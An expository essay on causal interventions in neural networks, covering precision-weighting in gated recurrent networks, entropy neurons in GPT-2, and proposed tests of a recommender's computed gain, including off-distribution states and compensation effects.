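Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, ran this kind of test on networks that read a sequence of 0s and 1s one step at a time and carry a state forward. A hidden probability determined how often a 1 appeared, and it jumped to a new random value about once every 75 observations. After each observation, the network had to give the probability that the next would be a 1.

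To predict well, a network should average over many observations while the hidden probability is stable and rely mainly on recent ones after it jumps. Bayes' rule gives the best possible prediction at each step and the precision of the estimate behind it, so the researchers knew the right precision.

They measured how strongly each network responded to a new observation by its effective learning rate:

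effective learning rate = (new prediction − old prediction) / (observation − old prediction)

If a network's prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.7 after it observes a 1, its gain is the change in prediction divided by the prediction error, 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. A researcher can calculate this gain from the network's behaviour, even if the network has no explicit gain.

Foucault and Meyniel compared four designs, each with 11 recurrent units, and trained 20 networks of each. The full design has gates, which multiply parts of the state by learned values between 0 and 1. It also has lateral connections, through which the units affect one another, and training adjusts all its connections. The other three designs each lack one of these features. The full design's predictions reached 99% of the optimal score, on a scale where a constant guess scores 0%. The score was 5.5 percentage points lower without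 the gates, 2.9 points lower without the lateral connections, and 11 points lower when the recurrent connections kept their random starting values.

#### Reading precision from the units

Because no unit in these networks is designed to represent precision, the researchers used a linear readout, a weighted sum of the 11 units' values. They fitted the weights by regression to the optimal precision, measured as half the logarithm of the inverse variance, then tested the readout on new sequences. In the full design, the median correlation between the readout and the optimal precision was 0.82, although training had rewarded only good predictions.

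A readout shows that information is present in a network but not that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

Foucault and Meyniel next compared the readout with behaviour. A more certain estimate should change less, so the correlation between precision and the next effective learning rate should be negative. The median correlation was −0.79 in the full design, compared with −0.88 for the optimal predictor.

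This correlation was not enough, as is clear from the networks without gates. Estimates near 0 or 1 tend to be more precise than estimates near 0.5, so a readout can appear to track precision when it mostly tracks the prediction. Foucault and Meyniel therefore calculated the mutual information between precision and prediction, which measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. It was 5.2 without gates, 0.7 in the full design and 0.6 for the optimal predictor. They concluded that the prediction produced the link between precision and learning rate in the networks without gates.

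#### Shifting precision while holding the prediction constant

To test whether precision affected the learning rate, they added a list of 11 numbers, q, to the units' values. It had to meet three conditions:

- q × prediction weights = 0
- q × precision weights = δ
- length of q = c

Each multiplication is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The first condition leaves the current prediction unchanged, and the second changes the precision readout by a chosen amount, δ. The third makes every disturbance the same size, so a bigger change in precision doesn't come with a bigger disturbance.

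For example, three units might have prediction weights of (1, 0, 0) and precision weights of (1, 1, 0). Adding (0, 0.3, 0.4) raises the precision readout by 0.3 without changing the prediction. The 0.4 affects neither readout, but brings the length of the added vector to 0.5. To raise precision by only 0.1 with a vector of the same length, the researcher would add (0, 0.1, 0.49).

Foucault and Meyniel did this at 1,000 time points with five sizes of change, and compared the next effective learning rate with and without the disturbance. In the full design, lowering the precision raised the learning rate roughly in proportion to the change. This relationship was absent in the other three designs. The slope in the full design differed significantly from the slope in each of the others (p < 0.001), treating each of the 20 networks per design, rather than each time point, as one observation.

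This is much better evidence than the published BFT correlations. The theory specified the direction of the effect, the intervention excluded the most obvious confound, and the result came from 20 trained networks. The missing effect in networks without gates is less informative, because precision and prediction normally move together in those networks, and shifting one while holding the other constant creates a state they would rarely reach. The test also covered only networks with 11 units. Networks with 1,000 units and no gates reached 97.6% of the optimal score, and they might also weigh observations by precision.

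The intervention experiment measured the learning rate but not accuracy. The evidence that precision-weighting improves predictions comes from comparing the designs, but removing gates or connections changes other things besides precision-weighting. A further test could hold the precision readout at its average throughout a sequence and measure how much worse the predictions become.

### Neurons that adjust a language model's confidence

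Later researchers used interventions to study confidence in language models. Just before the output, a normalisation step divides the model's final hidden state by its standard deviation. The model then calculates a score for each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A larger divisor shrinks all the scores by the same factor. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the probability. Doubling the divisor changes the scores to 1.5 and 0.5, and the first token's share falls to 73%. The ranking stays the same but the model is less confident, so the divisor controls a kind of gain on the whole output.

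*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) identified neurons (individual numbers in a feed-forward layer's expanded list) that appeared to act through this step. Fixing one of these neurons at a higher value greatly increased the divisor and made the predictions less certain. The researchers warned that this does not show that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text. They also found cases in which a higher value made the predictions more certain.

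In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the direct and total effects of these "entropy neurons" on natural text. To measure a neuron's total effect, they replaced its value with its average and recorded how much the model's prediction error changed. For the direct effect, they made the same replacement but kept the divisor at its original value. In GPT-2 Small, the two effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total, so much of their influence passed through the divisor.

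When a text repeats itself, some attention heads find the earlier occurrence and help the model copy what came next, which makes the model very confident. One entropy neuron becomes more active during the repetition. Preventing its value from rising above its earlier average reduced the uncertainty of the predictions by up to 70%. Making three of the copying heads attend only to the first token returned the neuron's activity to near its level before the repetition. These interventions show that the heads affect the neuron and that the neuron affects the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but prevented large errors when the model was confidently wrong.

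#### Replacing the divisor with a constant

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced every normalisation divisor in GPT-2 with a constant, which is similar to fixing every gain in BFT. Replacing all the divisors at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one by one and trained the model a little after each replacement, for 300 to 800 training steps in total. On filtered text, the resulting models had a loss only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model.

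In GPT-2 Medium, changing the entropy neurons no longer affected the loss, as expected once the divisor could not respond to them. The model also became overconfident. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the entropy neurons alone cannot explain an increase this large.

They conclude that normalisation cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The small average losses support this, but the largest model's average was taken over filtered text. On unfiltered text, its loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original GPT-2 XL, because it failed badly on a very small number of sequences. The filter had removed sequences with tokens that never appeared in the text used for the extra training. A constant can evidently work for typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, so anyone testing BFT's gain should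 report results for rare items separately.

The original way of finding entropy neurons, looking for unusually large output weights, works in GPT-2 but not in every model. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that in Llama-3-8B their weights are smaller than those of other neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The entropy neurons were largely the same and had similar weights, so the researchers concluded that these neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. That conclusion is too strong, because a neuron with the same weights can still become more or less active if its inputs change. Setting the neurons in the post-trained model to the values they have in the original model would test whether they contribute to the change in confidence.

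### The missing test of BFT

A researcher with a trained BFT could run a similar test without training anything. The program already calculates the gain K, so a few lines of code can replace it before the update h′ = h + K × e. Layer 2 is the best place to start because it is the last layer. Nothing uses the precision that leaves it, so its gain can affect the recommendations only through the hidden state. Changing the gain at Layer 1 would also change the states that Layer 2 attends to, and therefore Layer 2's attention weights and gain.

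The gain can be changed in several ways, which test different claims:

| Intervention | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Shift rare items' gains up until their average matches that of popular items | The average difference between rare and popular items |
| Set each of a rare item's 64 gains to the popular items' mean for that number | The average difference, and all variation among rare items |
| Fix every item's gains at the overall mean | All variation |

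To apply the shift, the researcher can add the same amount to the log-odds of every rare item's gain. Adding the published gap of about 0.53 raises a gain of 0.60 to 0.72 and one of 0.90 to 0.94, so an item in a noisy context still has a lower gain than one in a consistent context.

If the shift made no difference but fixing every gain reduced rare-item hits, the gain would be useful because it responds to context, not because it is lower for rare items on average. This is quite possible, because little of the variation in gain follows frequency.

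As when recording gains, the researcher has to choose whether "rare" refers to the input item or to the item to be predicted. One version of the test would change the gain wherever a rare item appears in a history. Another would change it at the last position, from which SASRec makes its recommendation, whenever the correct next item is rare.

The effect may be small, because the shift increases the attention output by only about 10%. Sports has 27,478 test cases for its rarest items. If SASRec's hit rate on these were 3.5%, BFT's improvement of 14.5% would be about 140 extra hits, and the intervention might remove only some of them. The researcher should therefore compare results on the same test cases with and without the change, and repeat this in all 20 trained networks.

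#### A benefit at run time or during training

Long and colleagues give two explanations of the improvement in the same appendix. One is the run-time mechanism. The other is that precision tracking acts as a "training-time regularizer" and helps the feed-forward layer learn better parameters for rare items. If so, the gain may have done most of its work by the time training ends. The explanations could both be partly right, but they predict different results when someone fixes the gain in the finished network. The hits per 1,000 rare test cases below are invented:

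| Gain during training | Gain during testing | Only run time matters | Only training matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Varying | Varying | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Varying | Constant | 35 | 40 | 37 |

The first two rows come from the retraining comparison and show only that a network with a varying gain gets five more hits than one without. With the last row included, the final column shows that three of those five hits depend on the gain at run time and two on what the network learned.

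If hits stayed at 40, that would be good evidence for the training explanation. A fall would be harder to interpret, because the feed-forward layer has learned to process the states that BFT's usual gains produce and might do worse with any unfamiliar gain, even if the original benefit arose in training. A fall to 25, for example, would be larger than the whole benefit, so the intervention must have caused some other damage.

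One control is to shift popular items' gains by the same amount. If their hit rate fell just as much, the network would be sensitive to changed gains in general, and we would learn little about rare items from the result. Another control is to train the network briefly with its gain fixed, as Baroni and colleagues did with GPT-2's divisors. If rare-item hits quickly returned to 40, the network could evidently keep the benefit without a varying gain, but this wouldn't show how it achieved the benefit before the extra training.

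#### The proposed swap of gate and gain

Long and colleagues propose replacing the gated language model's gate with the computed gain, but they leave this test to future work. They predict that the change would make little difference at the text lengths used in training and would improve results more and more as texts get longer.

The swap would be hard to interpret in this form because the two quantities differ in size. In the last seven layers, the gate averages about 0.3 and the computed gain is between 0.6 and 0.85. Replacing the gate with the gain would make the attention output two to three times as large, which could damage the model even if the theory were right. A fairer test would choose the prior precision so that the gain equals the average gate on short texts. The swap would then change only how the gain responds to length and context.

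### States that the network never reaches by itself

An imposed value can put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found such states with three common intervention methods and gave a geometric reason to expect them. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle.

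Their worked example shows how this can mislead a researcher. A small network has three hidden units and outputs class A if any of them is active. Natural examples of class A activate the first or second unit, while examples of class B activate none. No natural example activates the third. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to two examples of class B, and both switch to class A as expected. But one switches only because the third unit has become active, so that switch is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered state back into the natural range for class A, this switch disappeared.

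Setting rare items' gains to the popular items' mean carries the same risk. A single gain of 0.85 is probably common among rare items, but a rare item may never have all 64 gains at the popular items' means at once. Setting every gain to 0 or 1 would be worse, since the formula can't produce either value when both precisions are positive.

If a change produces an unnatural state but doesn't alter what later layers compute, it can't affect a conclusion about the output. But a change may have no effect for some inputs and a large one for others, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing many contexts and reporting how far the altered states are from natural ones.

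*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score language-model answers, includes a check of this kind. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a state's distance from the average in standard deviations, accounting for correlations. Suppose two gains usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, the distance is about 1.0. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, the distance is about 4.5, although neither value is unusual by itself.

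By default, the library flags any distance above 2. This is too strict for long lists of numbers. If BFT's 64 gains followed a normal distribution, the typical distance of a natural state would be about 8, so the check would flag nearly everything. A better check would first calculate the distances for ordinary inputs, then flag an altered state only if its distance is greater than, say, 99% of those.

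### Compensation by other parts of the network

An intervention can also have too little effect because other parts of the network compensate for the change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this the "hydra effect". Hu and colleagues add that when researchers remove attention heads from language models, the amount of compensation varies from input to input.

BFT has at least one step that could hide a change in gain, which is the normalisation of the state before the feed-forward layer. If the attention output points in the same direction as the state, a higher gain only makes the state longer, and normalisation removes the extra length, so the feed-forward layer receives the same input as before.

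Comparing direct and total effects can reveal compensation. The researcher changes the gain and measures the loss of hits twice, once normally (the total effect) and once with the feed-forward layer's output held at its original value (the direct effect). If the total effect is a loss of one hit per thousand and the direct effect is a loss of five, the feed-forward layer made up for four of the five lost hits. A researcher who measured only the total effect would conclude that the gain hardly matters.

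Compensation can also develop over time. Hu and colleagues describe research showing that temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupted their song at once. Permanent damage to the same region also caused problems, but the birds later recovered. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so its effect can overstate the region's own role. Changing the gain in a trained BFT resembles the temporary silencing, while retraining with a fixed gain gives the network time to adapt. If the sudden change reduced rare-item hits but the retrained network did as well as the original, the trained BFT would rely on its gain, but the gain would not be necessary for good recommendations.

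### Causal relevance and causal role

Even a clear fall in rare-item hits would show only that the gain matters, not what it does. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (whether changing it affects behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). They advise researchers to state the proposed operation and work out which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

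BFT's gain could have several roles. Its designers say that it discounts noisy context. But it might also pass on information about popularity, or simply keep the hidden state at a size that the next layer can process. Setting the gain to a wrong value could reduce hits in each case, so the researcher needs tests on which the accounts disagree:

| Proposed role | Where a higher gain should do harm | Effect of restoring the state's original length afterwards |
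|---|---|---|
| Discounts noisy context | Mainly in noisy histories | Most of the harm remains |
| Passes on popularity | Wherever it makes items look more popular than they are | Most of the harm remains |
| Controls the size of the state | In noisy and consistent histories alike | The harm disappears |

Foucault and Meyniel came closer to identifying a role than a simple removal would have, because precision-weighting specified which way the learning rate should move.

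A comparable test of BFT could add noise by replacing a quarter of the items in a user's history with random ones of similar popularity. The scatter of the attended values should rise and the gain should fall. This alone is weak evidence, because the formula lowers the gain when scatter rises, whether or not that helps. Running the noisy history again with the gains recorded from the original history would show whether it helps. If the network finds 30 correct items per thousand with its own lower gains and 26 with the original gains, lowering the gain protects the recommendations from noise. If it finds 30 both times, the gain responds to noise, but this doesn't improve the recommendations.
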